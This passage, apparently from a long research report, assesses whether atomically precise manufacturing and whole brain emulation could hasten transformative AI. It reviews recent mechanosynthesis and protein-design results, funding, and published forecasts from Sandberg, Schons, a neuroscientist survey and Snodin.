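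The interviewees generally found it plausible that some form of APM was possible in principle. Marblestone thought it appeared compatible with known physics, though many of Drexler's specific ideas might turn out to be wrong. Moriarty expected it to work for only a limited range of materials, and Jones doubted that engineers could progress from soft machines to hard ones. Open Philanthropy concluded that scientists had reached no consensus on feasibility, and it knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation.

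Several findings of the investigation help explain the disagreement. Very few people had worked on the question, and Drexler had done much of the work himself. Some critics objected to assemblers, although he was defending factories. The term "APM" was also vague enough that people could agree it was possible while disagreeing about its speed, materials, product size or ability to copy itself. Beckstead could not establish which of these features each interviewee considered realistic.

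The investigation was deliberately brief, and Beckstead did not try to judge the technical arguments himself, so it should not count as an independent verdict on the physics. Five people, two of them prominent advocates, are too few to represent scientific opinion. Their agreement is still informative, because Jones and Moriarty knew the subject well and had no wish to defend Drexler, and neither thought every form of APM was impossible.

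### Would the products be cheap?

Cheap raw materials and self-copying machinery might not be enough to make the products cheap. Jones objects that a product's price, like a transistor's, has to cover the cost of development as well as materials. If development cost $100 billion, a manufacturer that recovered this from 100,000 tonnes of products would have to add $1,000 to the price of each kilogram, which is already Snodin's whole price limit for consequential APM. Snodin also suggests that the machinery might be too unreliable, or too expensive to maintain, for its products to be cheap.

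These are good reasons to doubt that APM would make cars and houses cheap, but they are much weaker reasons to doubt that it would make computers cheap. At a million dollars a gram, the 0.15 grams of Drexler's processors needed to match the largest AI data centre would cost only $150,000. To matter for AI, APM therefore does not have to be cheap by the kilogram, but the factory does have to make working circuits in large numbers, and those circuits have to use little energy.

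Once a factory exists, friction therefore matters more to AI than Smalley's or Jones's other objections. If friction and other losses multiplied the total energy use of Drexler's computer by 100, its theoretical advantage over an Nvidia H100 would fall from 12,000-fold to 120-fold. The thousandfold fall in the price of computing considered earlier would then be much harder to achieve. Electronic circuits made by APM would avoid the friction of sliding rods, though the factory that made them would still have moving parts.

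### From soft machines to hard ones

Critics have their strongest case on the path to atomically precise manufacturing, which is also what supporters disagree about most. Freitas and Merkle want to develop scanning probe microscopes until they can build diamond structures directly. Drexler prefers to start with biological molecules, an approach that goes back to his 1981 paper, *Molecular engineering*.

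One early machine Drexler proposes is a kind of printer, made of biological molecules and working in liquid. Light would control small motors that move the printer's head in steps of about a nanometre. The head would uncover chosen sites on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach there. The printer would not be stiff enough to position small molecules precisely, but it could help to make stiffer machines. Later machines would gradually use conveyors and arms in place of the liquid. Drexler would keep the liquid for as long as possible, because it carries molecules about and turns them to every angle without any machinery.

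Jones also favours starting with soft materials, but he told GiveWell that nobody knows how to make the transition to hard ones, although he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds. Soft machines need water and thermal motion, while hard ones need a vacuum and stiffness, so a design that suits one environment is likely to fail in the other. Drexler's plan to change one function at a time is a sensible answer in outline, but it would be much more convincing if every intermediate machine had a worked-out design and a use that would fund the next one.

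Arguments about physics cannot fill this gap. A forecaster who was certain that a diamond factory could exist would still not know whether building one would take ten years or two hundred. To conclude that APM will hasten AI, the forecaster also needs evidence of a development path short enough to finish before transformative AI arrives by other means.

Molecular machinery does not have to be made of diamond, however. Jones suggested in 2014 that advances in soft nanomachines could give engineers better control of electrons and light, and might improve computers within 20 years. If so, an AI developer could benefit from molecular machinery even if Jones's other claims are all correct.

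## How far has building things atom by atom got?

Researchers can bond a few carbon atoms to chosen spots on a silicon surface, and they have built a protein that walks along a strand of DNA. But nobody has built a machine that makes useful products by positioning molecules. Engineers are trying to build one by two paths. On the hard path, which Freitas and Merkle favour, they use scanning tunnelling microscopes (STMs) to build stiff structures directly on a solid surface. On the soft path, which Drexler favours, they design proteins and DNA that assemble themselves in water, and hope to use these to make stiffer machines later.

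### From sliding atoms to bonding them

In 1989 the physicist Don Eigler used a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) at IBM to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface. The atoms only rested on the cold metal, so Eigler could drag them about, but they did not form a solid object. A useful product needs covalent bonds, in which neighbouring atoms share electrons.

Other researchers soon found that electrons from an STM tip can break covalent bonds and knock single hydrogen atoms off hydrogen-coated silicon. If they then let in a gas, its molecules react only where the hydrogen is missing. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, note that laboratories have used this method to make single-atom transistors. But the gas molecules land in random orientations, and the method can precisely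 place only a few elements, such as phosphorus and arsenic.

Carrying atoms on the tip itself would give more control. But researchers rarely know exactly how the atoms at the end of a tip are arranged, and the arrangement can change whenever the tip touches something.

Barrera and colleagues work at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose research team includes Freitas and Merkle. They got round the problem by swapping the roles of the microscope's probe and surface. Their moving probe is a silicon pyramid with a clean, flat top tens of nanometres across. Molecules scattered on the surface below each have three legs that bond to the surface, a rigid cage like a tiny piece of diamond, and a head of two carbon atoms capped by a protective iodine atom. As the probe passes over, each molecule acts as a sharp tip pointing upwards and produces an image of the probe's flat top. The same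 molecule can then serve as a tool that adds atoms to the probe or pulls them off. Once a tool is spent, the researchers move the probe to another.

Barrera and colleagues tested this by pulling single hydrogen atoms off the probe. The transfer releases about 2 electronvolts of energy, but a barrier blocks it while the tool is too far away. Pushing the probe and tool together removes the barrier, so the hydrogen atom moves across without heat or an electric current. They removed the target atom in 27 of 28 trials.

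### Eighteen carbon atoms in an X

Adding atoms is harder than removing them, because the new atoms have to end up in the right arrangement. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, a preprint from the same company, managed it at 4 degrees above absolute zero. They placed carbon atoms two at a time:

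1. They used a voltage pulse to remove two hydrogen atoms from neighbouring rows on the probe's silicon surface, which left two silicon atoms ready to bond.
2. They knocked the iodine off a tool molecule, well away from the building site, to expose its pair of carbon atoms.
3. They lined the tool up between the two silicon atoms, turned the voltage off, and brought the surfaces together, going 0.05 nanometres deeper on each attempt.
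4. One carbon atom bonded to one of the silicon atoms. As they pulled back, the pair broke away from the tool, and its other carbon atom bonded to the second silicon atom.

The team repeated this to arrange nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X. They also pressed new tools against pairs already in place, which bonded carbon to carbon and extended each pair into a chain of four.

| Step | Successes | Rate |
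|---|---|---|
| Bond a carbon pair to silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Bond another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the neighbouring pair too | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the steps fail independently, all four succeed about 70% of the time, producing a structure of eight carbon atoms. At the success rate of the first step, a structure of 100 pairs would be built without errors about once in 900 attempts. The overall error rate was about 7%, nearly seven million times the rate Drexler's simplest complete system could tolerate.

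The researchers can look at the structure after each step, so they may be able to repair some mistakes. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a companion preprint (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), describes a simple repair in which a tool picks up a stray silicon atom left by an earlier step. It also shows how much depends on chemical design. On bare silicon without prepared sites, the original tool delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%. It often pulled out a silicon atom instead, because the bond holding the carbon to the tool was about as strong as the new bond to the surface.

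The company then made a tool for removing silicon. It had shorter legs, and a carbon atom replaced the germanium atom that had held the head to the cage. The stronger bond to the head made a large difference. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and in all 100 at 77 degrees, a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen can provide. The team also used it to carve an L shape by removing about ten atoms in sequence. This is very encouraging for the hard path, although 100 successes in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

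These results answer part of Smalley's old objection, since a machine has now made several chosen reactions happen by position alone, but they do not show that many reactions can be made to work this way. The structures are also almost flat, and their makers inferred what they had built by comparing microscope images with simulations. Other laboratories will find the work hard to check in detail because the company treats the data behind Blue and colleagues' results as intellectual property.

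### An AI that moves molecules at Oak Ridge

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have used AI to automate much of the tedious work of operating a scanning tunneling microscope (STM). *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko et al., 2025) describes a system that pushes carbon monoxide molecules across very cold copper. A vision program finds the molecules, and another program assigns each one to a target. A reinforcement-learning model then chooses the voltage, current and speed for each push. It was trained with a reward that rises as the molecule gets closer to its target.

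The system arranged 37 molecules in a regular pattern that makes the electrons on the copper surface behave somewhat like those in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), this took about 900 moves over 25 hours. Each molecule needed about 24 moves on average, so the pattern grew by only one molecule every 40 minutes.

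The same article's opening claim that the AI worked for more than 25 hours without a human operator is misleading. Narasimha and colleagues call the process semi-automated, because a person had to restore the tip whenever its shape changed. Like Eigler's xenon atoms, the molecules also slide into place without bonding to one another. Oak Ridge has therefore automated moving molecules but not bonding them, which CBN has shown how to do. A system that did both would be a considerable advance.

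### The "nanofabricator" of August 2026

In August 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT.com said in a headline that AI could use a "nanofabricator" to assemble matter one atom at a time. The machine is the NANOFABRICATOR PRO, from the Danish company ATLANT 3D. In its launch statement, ATLANT 3D (2026) called it the first physical platform for AI-driven materials discovery and said it would let researchers make and test materials that AI models propose.

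ATLANT 3D's machine prints thin films but cannot place individual atoms. *Unique Direct Processing Platform Technology* describes a tiny nozzle that delivers reactive gases to chosen areas of a surface. The gases react until they have covered the area and then stop, so an operator can build up a film roughly one layer of atoms at a time. This gives excellent control of the film's thickness but much less control of its width. According to ATLANT 3D's *NANOFABRICATOR® PRO*, the lines it draws are 50 to 400 micrometres wide. Even the narrowest is more than 300,000 carbon–carbon bonds across. The machine may well be useful for testing new chip materials, but it is not a step towards atomically precise manufacturing.

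### Proteins and DNA that assemble themselves

On the soft path, the designer chooses a sequence of DNA letters or amino acids that will fold into the right shape by itself and stick to the right neighbours. Thermal motion brings the parts together, so the designer does not have to put each one in place, and trillions of copies can form at once in a test tube.

DNA is the easier material to design with because its letters pair according to simple rules. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) reports that researchers have folded DNA into boxes, gears and rotors, and that even a small batch can contain 10¹² copies. A typical flat structure has about 200 points where a chemist can attach a chosen molecule. These points are about 7 nanometres apart, which is far too coarse to build a solid atom by atom but may be fine enough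 to hold larger parts in place.

Proteins offer finer control and can speed up chemical reactions, as enzymes do, but making them move usefully is much harder. A protein that walks has to grip a track, change shape or swing forward, and let go at the right moment. Trossmann and Höcker explain in *Protein engineering* (2026) that natural motor proteins are so complex that researchers struggle to work out how they operate, which is one reason for trying to build simpler ones from scratch.

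Nilsson, Robertson and colleagues have built a protein called Tumbleweed that walks along DNA (*Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track*, 2026). It has three legs, and each foot grips a different site on the DNA only when a particular chemical is present. The researchers wash a different pair of chemicals over it every seven seconds, so that one foot lets go and another takes hold. Tumbleweed moves 16 nanometres with each step and took up to 11 steps before it fell off or the researchers lost track of it.

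Tumbleweed is not yet reliable. A foot reached the intended site about 65% of the time and a more distant one 35% of the time. On a long track, the researchers' model predicts a speed of about 1.2 nanometres a second and a run of only three to six steps. Tumbleweed walks only when someone changes the liquid, and it does not carry or build anything. Still, an artificial protein that steps on command is a start towards the parts Drexler's proposed molecular printer would need, which must move in controlled steps of about a nanometre.

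### What AI has added to protein design

For most of the past 40 years, designing a new protein was slow and usually unsuccessful. Three AI programs have changed this. *De novo protein design*, a 2026 review, describes how researchers typically use them together. RFdiffusion generates the shape of a protein's backbone, ProteinMPNN chooses a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and AlphaFold2 predicts how the sequence will fold, so researchers can discard designs that look wrong before making any.

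The improvement in the middle step is easy to measure, because researchers can give a program the backbone of a natural protein and check how much of the natural sequence it recovers. According to *From Algorithms to Assets*, ProteinMPNN recovers 52.4%, compared with 32.9% for Rosetta, the leading older program, and is more than 200 times faster. It has also rescued designs that had failed in the laboratory.

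Many designs still fail, but laboratories no longer have to test very many. *An improved model for prediction of de novo designed proteins* gives success rates of 10% or more for proteins meant to stick to certain kinds of target, so a laboratory would expect to test about ten designs or fewer for each one that worked. Researchers used to need large-scale screening and rounds of artificial evolution to get a good result. The designs are also becoming more ambitious. Castro, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate single-domain scaffolding of three nonoverlapping protein epitopes using deep learning*, made small proteins that each hold three separate pieces of a virus in their correct shapes, where earlier successes had mostly involved one.

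### Has AI removed the main obstacle?

The soft path stalled after Drexler's 1981 paper because protein design turned out to be extremely difficult. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, Drexler (2024) argued that these deep learning programs have removed this obstacle. He expects design to become the bottleneck again at later stages, and AI to determine the rate of progress then too.

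He is right about the obstacle he had in mind in 1981, designing proteins that fold as intended. But a machine also needs proteins that move, and present design methods have difficulty producing the kind of movement a motor requires. Nilsson and colleagues therefore made Tumbleweed mostly from natural protein parts whose behaviour biologists already understood. Researchers have designed protein hinges, switches and an axle with a rotor from scratch, but getting such parts to work together remains a separate problem.

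Making something large is another problem. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is running a programme on materials that proteins assemble. ARIA's *Universal Fabricators* explains that researchers can design a single protein but cannot yet direct trillions of them to organise into a material that a person could hold. ARIA calls this the "Protein Assembly Problem", and its decision to fund the programme suggests that AI has not already solved it.

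Even if that problem were solved, nobody has a worked-out design for the step from soft machines to hard ones. In the current version of his article, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler acknowledges that the chain of developments "remains long" and runs through several more generations of materials and devices. He also tells readers that they can largely set the subject aside when thinking about AI policy. He argues well that the soft path will be faster than it looked in 2020, but he gives no date for completing it.

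### From one atom a minute to a kilogram in three days

Snodin's definition of consequential APM requires a kilogram of machinery to make a kilogram of product in three days. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and three days is 259,200 seconds, so the machinery has to place about 2 × 10²⁰ atoms a second. Oak Ridge's microscope makes about one move a minute. Even if every move fixed one atom permanently in place, the microscope would be about 10²² times too slow.

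| Machinery | Atoms placed per second | Time to make a kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| One microscope at one atom a minute | 0.017 | 10²⁰ years |
| A million microscopes at one atom a second each | 10⁶ | 1.6 trillion years |
| A million of Drexler's machines at a million atoms a second each | 10¹² | 1.6 million years |
| 200 trillion of Drexler's machines | 2 × 10²⁰ | 3 days |

Neither better microscopes nor faster machines would be enough to close this gap. Even if each machine performed a million operations a second, as Drexler hoped, the job would still take 200 trillion machines. An ordinary factory making a million of them every second would need about six years to produce that many.

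Machines that build more machines could get there much sooner, because their number would grow exponentially. Starting from one machine, 48 doublings give more than 200 trillion. If each doubling took three days, all 48 would take less than five months. The kilogram of machinery in Snodin's definition is therefore plausible only if the machinery can make most of its own parts.

Today's microscopes cannot start this process. Drexler's simplest complete system has about 20 million atoms. Placing them at one a minute would take 38 years, and at CBN's error rate more than a million of them would be wrong. The finished machine would also have to work and be able to build another. An STM is a large instrument with a vacuum chamber and a refrigerator, and it cannot make anything like itself.

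The soft path has a large advantage because living cells already copy themselves and the protein-making machinery inside them. Nilsson and colleagues grew the two halves of Tumbleweed in bacteria. Even the scarcer half yielded 0.3 milligrams per litre, which is more than a thousand trillion molecules. Cells cannot make diamond gears or transistors this way. To make those, engineers would have to build hard machines that copy themselves, or find a way for proteins to assemble hard materials directly.

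AI developers could benefit from far less than a kilogram of atomically precise hardware. The 0.15 grams of Drexler's processors that would match the largest AI data centre contain about 7.5 × 10²¹ atoms. Making them over a year would take about 240 million machines, each placing a million atoms a second. Chip makers already produce billions of tiny parts at once, so they might conceivably make that many moving tips without self-copying. But the tips would have to work tens of millions of times as fast as Oak Ridge's microscope and make far fewer mistakes than CBN's tools. Each tip would also need a way to reload, since a CBN tool is used up after delivering two atoms. Self-copying is essential for cheap bulk manufacturing, but the first useful computers may not need it.

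### Who pays for the work

The largest known project aimed explicitly at APM belongs to CBN Nano Technologies. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019), the government put C$40 million into a C$220 million project to manufacture with atomic precision on a commercial scale. BetaKit reported that the other C$180 million would come from CBN Nano's sister company, the Canadian Bank Note Company, which makes passports and banknotes and hoped to use the technology for security features that forgers could not copy. This is a sensible early product because a security feature might be valuable even if it contained very little material.

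| Funder | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Bank Note Company | CBN's hard-path research | C$180 million |
| Canadian government | CBN's hard-path research | C$40 million |
| ARIA | 11 British-funded teams using proteins to assemble materials | £50 million |
| US Department of Energy | Oak Ridge's AI-run microscope | Not published in the paper |

Some of this money is for work other than APM in Drexler's sense. ARIA wants its teams to make hollow optical fibres, membranes with pores of an exact size, and magnets without rare-earth elements. Oak Ridge's funding is for quantum information research. Protein design receives much more money from other sources, mostly because it is useful for making drugs, so the soft path can progress without anyone paying for APM. The hard path depends more on a few committed funders.

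CBN's budget averages about US$34 million a year over five years. The world spends roughly 3,000 to 6,000 times as much on AI research and development. More money might speed up the hard path considerably, since few people have ever worked on it, but the project has already taken longer than planned. Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, described it as a five-year effort to commercialise the technology. Seven years later, the largest carbon pattern in Cowie and colleagues' preprint contains 18 atoms.

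## What probabilities and dates have experts given?

Most forecasters who have put a date on the first human brain emulation chose one between the late 2040s and about 2125. Published dates for atomically precise manufacturing (APM) are much rarer. Snodin, who has explained his guess most fully, gives advanced nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2110 if it is possible at all. These estimates cover only when a technology will arrive. The chance that it also speeds up AI must be lower, because it could arrive too late or cost too much to make a difference.

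Few people have published forecasts of either kind. For predictions about emulation, *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites four works, none published after 2016.

### How Sandberg's simulation works

The best-known date for human brain emulation is 2064, and it comes from a computer simulation. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, repeated the same calculation 100,000 times with randomly chosen inputs, then counted how often each arrival date came up. Each run has six steps:

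1. Choose how detailed the emulation must be. The choices centre roughly on level 5 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, at which the model tracks voltages and ion channels. The level determines how much computing power the emulation needs.
2. Choose a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget of $1–10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
3. Choose a future path for the price of computing, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of past prices. Computing is ready in the first year that the budget buys enough power to run one emulation at human speed.
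4. Choose a year within the next 30 when serious research on scanning whole brains begins, and add the time needed to build a working scanner, typically about ten years.
5. Choose how long neuroscientists take, from the same starting year, to learn to turn a scan into a working model. This varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. Take the latest of the three dates for computing, scanning and neuroscience.

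Suppose in one run, research begins in 2030, the scanner takes 12 years, the neuroscience takes 35, and computing becomes affordable in 2058. The scanner is ready in 2042, but nobody can interpret the scans until 2065, so the answer for that run is 2065.

Among the runs that reach emulation, a quarter do so by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% do so before 2040. Computing is the last requirement met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

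The 2064 figure comes from the third version of Sandberg's paper. The first two versions used a different set of computing prices, which gives 2059.

### Why the median could also be 2059 or 2115

The 2064 median excludes the 20% of runs in which computing stops getting cheaper too soon for emulation ever to happen. With those runs included, the chance of an emulation by 2064 falls from 50% to 40% and does not reach 50% until the early 2070s. Sandberg did not intend the 20% as a serious estimate of failure. He also assumed that the scientific problem can be solved, so the simulation ignores the possibility that no computer can reproduce a brain or that a scan cannot capture what matters.

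Sandberg tried other assumptions about computing prices and left everything else the same:

| Assumption about computing prices | Runs in which emulation never arrives | A quarter of successes by | Half by | Three quarters by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version, progress eventually levels off | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 |
| Older price data, progress eventually levels off | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 |
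| Steady exponential progress | None, given enough time | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 |

Assuming steady exponential progress gives the latest dates, later even than assuming progress levels off, because the exponential curve follows the slower long-term trend and misses a speed-up after 2000. Changing the assumption about progress can move the median by more than half a century. Sandberg acknowledged such weaknesses, called the inputs "the author's own guesses", and recommended treating the predictions with great caution.

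Some of those guesses now look wrong. The simulation sets no budget for scanning, yet the fast microscopes for a one-year scan would cost about $4 billion, four times Sandberg's largest computing budget. Raising that money could delay emulation well beyond his dates. But his $1 billion limit on computing looks too low now that a single AI data centre can cost $38 billion, and a higher limit would bring the dates forward. Sandberg also assumed that memory would be affordable years before processing power, but memory is the main bottleneck for the simpler brain model that djbinder used.

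Which of the required technologies arrives last may matter more for AI than the date of the first emulation. If computing comes last, the first emulation needs between $1 million and $1 billion of hardware. Sandberg thought that emulations would start to compete with human workers at roughly $1 million each, so most early emulations would be too expensive. If neuroscience comes last, computers may have been getting cheaper for decades while researchers struggled to interpret the scans. A million dollars might then pay for hundreds of emulations at once, and in some runs for billions, though Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases.

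### Schons's late 2040s

Max Schons, who led the project behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, has made the most detailed recent forecast. In a 2026 essay for Asimov Press, he expected an accurate emulation of an animal such as a fruit fly or young zebrafish within three to eight years. He thought a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

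Schons describes these budgets and dates as optimistic. The mouse and human dates assume that the small-animal emulation succeeds, which he thinks would probably take around $100 million. Even if it does, he says the mouse could take up to ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, and costs could easily be ten times as high. On his estimates, a human emulation could therefore arrive any time from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. He gives no probability for any of these years, so "late 2040s" is not a median like Sandberg's 2064.

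The forecast is based on discussions with more than 50 researchers and on trends in cost and performance. It depends partly on costs continuing to fall. At current equipment prices, Schons estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, more than his forecast allows for the whole emulation.

The 2030s date for a mouse emulation also looks tight, because it would leave modellers only a few years to turn a map of the brain into a working emulation. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years just to map a mouse brain. According to Schons, the US National Institutes of Health plans to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

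Schons considered whether AI should make his dates earlier. He expects it to speed up some steps enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another. Many of those steps involve handling brain tissue, and chemistry limits the speed of that work.

Schons also predicts much less than the emulated researcher in Karnofsky's and Hanson's arguments. He expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, without any one person's memories or personality. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder says that such forecasts generally refer to simulating a brain for a few seconds, with synapses that do not change. An emulation like that would be a scientific triumph, but it could not do a person's job. One that kept a person's skills and continued to learn would presumably arrive later, and Schons gives no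 date for it.

Other recent statements provide little independent support. In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* repeated the estimate of three to eight years for a fly or zebrafish and put human emulation "a few decades away". Anton Arkhipov, a researcher at the institute, and Philip Shiu of Eon Systems are both co-authors of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the report that Schons led. That report is also meant to attract new people to the field. With fewer than 500 people working directly on emulation, almost everyone who knows enough to make a detailed forecast has some interest in the field's success, though that doesn't make the dates wrong.

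### What neuroscientists outside the field expect

A much larger group gave later dates. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 for *What are memories made of?*. Most had presented work at a conference on computational neuroscience, and 33 were experts on how the brain stores memories. The researchers asked each neuroscientist for the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human.

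| Brain | Schons's forecast (2026) | Neuroscientists' median year for 10% confidence | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | No date | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Fruit fly or young zebrafish | 2029–2034 | Not in the survey | Not in the survey | Not in the survey |
| Mouse | 2030s, or up to ten years later | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

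The neuroscientists expected a longer wait for an emulated worm than Schons expects for a fly, which has hundreds of times as many neurons. Part of the reason may be that Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues had them apply a specific standard, defining an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from the original's. Schons wants an accurate, well-validated model, which might fall short of that.

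If the typical respondent's confidence rises steadily between 2075 and 2125, it is about 30% in 2100. The 2125 date is approximate, because respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 to 2150. An answer of 2125 could mean any year from about 2110 to 2137.

Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that anyone could, even in theory, emulate an animal's long-term memory using only its preserved brain and what is generally known about its species. Adding recordings of the living animal raised this to 62%. Yet the median respondent was 90% confident that a human emulation would exist by 2200. These answers could all be right if researchers found some other method, or if a human emulation did not need the original's memories, but it seems more likely that many people answered the questions about dates rather quickly.

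Only 7% of the conference group and 12% of the memory experts replied. The invitation mentioned the neuroscience of memory but not emulation, so emulation enthusiasts had no special reason to take part. Kendziorra works for a foundation that promotes preserving people after death, which appeals mainly to those who think revival is possible. Any bias from this would probably have made the survey's dates earlier, yet they are among the latest published. The survey is therefore the best evidence of what neuroscientists in general think, though most of them have never studied what emulation would require.

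### Five years or a century

People who have studied emulation can disagree just as widely. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting of about 30 researchers in Oxfordshire in May 2023. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, discussed the potential for uploading a human brain within five years. He thought scanning every synapse could take less than a year and cost under $100 million. At the same meeting, Hanson suggested that the age of emulations could begin "in the next century", probably meaning within the next hundred years.

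McIntyre's five-year prediction runs until May 2028 and now looks almost certain to fail. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, and the price he gave for scanning a human brain is one-fortieth of the estimated cost of fast microscopes alone. Hanson's prediction is too vague to test, and he did not derive it from any model.

Respondents in at least one survey have compared emulation with nanotechnology directly. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports the views of people who work on preserving bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them. Asked which method of revival would be available first, 14 respondents (64%) chose whole brain emulation, five chose conventional cell repair, and two chose molecular nanotechnology.

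The group is tiny and has an obvious interest in the answer. The question also favours emulation, because repairing a dead brain molecule by molecule is probably much harder than making computer chips with APM. Someone could reasonably expect emulation to revive the dead before APM does, and still expect cheap APM chips before either kind of revival.

### Is advanced nanotechnology possible at all?

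Snodin has a relevant PhD and had worked on the subject for the equivalent of about nine months full-time when he published *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* in 2022. Before guessing any dates, he estimated, for each grade of the technology, the chance that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could build it.

| Technology | Snodin's chance that it is possible |
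|---|---|
| Core APM | Certain, because ribosomes exist |
| Complex APM | 50% |
| Consequential APM | 5–25% |
| Advanced nanotechnology of any kind | 20–70% |

Snodin got his range for consequential APM by multiplying two guesses: a 50% chance that complex APM is possible and, if it is, a 10–50% chance that it could also meet his conditions on price, performance and speed. He rated advanced nanotechnology about three times as likely because it includes many designs that nobody has thought of yet.

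Snodin took hope from Drexler's plausible sketch of a route to APM and from critics' failure to prove it impossible, but tempered that hope because complicated projects seldom turn out as people expect. He said his numbers were very unstable and based on fairly shallow thinking.

His median date of 2110 applies only if advanced nanotechnology is possible. Without that condition there may be no median date, since a technology with a 40% chance of being possible has at most a 40% chance of ever arriving. If the chance that it is possible is 50%, his estimates imply a 25% chance that it arrives by 2110. His full range for the chance that it is possible, 20–70%, implies a 10–35% chance of arrival by that date.

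Snodin also guessed that researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way to APM in the previous 35 years. At that rate, the remaining 90% would take another 315 years, so a date of 2110 requires progress about three and a half times as fast. He had several reasons to expect some acceleration: hardly anyone had yet made a well-funded attempt, AI was already improving protein modelling, and transformative AI might speed up everything. But the first steps towards APM have few commercial uses, so companies have little reason to pay for them.

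According to Snodin, Hanson guessed in 2013 that something roughly equivalent to advanced nanotechnology was 100 to 300 years away. Snodin's median is close to the early end of that range. Extrapolating from the past rate of progress gives a date slightly later than the range.

### The sum behind 4 to 5% by 2040

Snodin also estimated the chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040. He estimated the chance that it arrives before transformative AI and the chance that it arrives afterwards, then added the two.

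| Order of events | How he reached the figure | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced nanotechnology by 2040, not preceded by transformative AI | A direct guess | 1–2% |
| Transformative AI first, then advanced nanotechnology by 2040 | 16% × 50% × 40% | About 3% |
| Either | The sum | 4–5% |

In the second row, 16% is the chance of transformative AI by 2040, and 50% is the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible. The 40% is the chance that, if both are true, somebody develops advanced nanotechnology in the time left before 2040.

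Only the 1–2% counts as evidence that nanotechnology will hasten transformative AI. The rest, which is the larger part of the total, covers cases where transformative AI has already arrived.

That smaller figure also depends on when people expect transformative AI. Snodin's 16% by 2040 was in line with Cotra's 2020 forecast, but in 2022 she moved her median forward to 2040, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). If 50% replaces 16% in Snodin's sum, the chance that nanotechnology follows AI by 2040 rises from 3% to 10%. The chance that it arrives without AI coming first should fall, because Snodin based his 1–2% on an 84% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2040. If that chance is 50% and nothing else changes, the 1–2% shrinks to roughly 0.6–1.2%. A forecaster who expects AI sooner should therefore think advanced nanotechnology more likely by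 2040, but less likely to have helped bring about the AI.

Eth independently guessed 1% for nearly the same event and said he might revise that by up to a factor of ten. His estimate is close to Snodin's, but the two worked at the same institute and probably shared many assumptions.

One reader of Snodin's article thought a 1–2% chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 was "astonishingly high" and put it below 1 in 10,000. The reader argued that no existing programme leads there by then, and that success would take several successive breakthroughs by a small number of researchers within about three generations of graduate students. Snodin largely agreed about the obstacles, but replied that nobody should be 99.99% confident about something so poorly understood. In his main scenario, a powerful but not yet transformative AI greatly speeds up the research.

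The reader has a good case about human researchers working as they do now, and the slow growth of CBN's carbon structures since 2022 supports it. Snodin's scenario looks stronger than it did in 2022, because AI has become much better at designing proteins and at scientific work generally. But that scenario also means his 1–2% mostly covers cases where AI speeds up nanotechnology, which then speeds up more advanced AI. If the first AI is already that useful to scientists, nanotechnology may not have much time to contribute.

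Another reader, who had once been involved in a relevant start-up, was far more optimistic about what money could achieve. He thought an organisation as competent as the Apollo programme could probably develop Drexler's technology in under ten years for around a billion dollars. He did not expect anybody to try, because profits would take a long time and the first company to succeed might soon lose its customers to imitators. The two readers disagreed about how hard the engineering is, but both expected little progress without a much larger effort.

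### A prediction market at 41%

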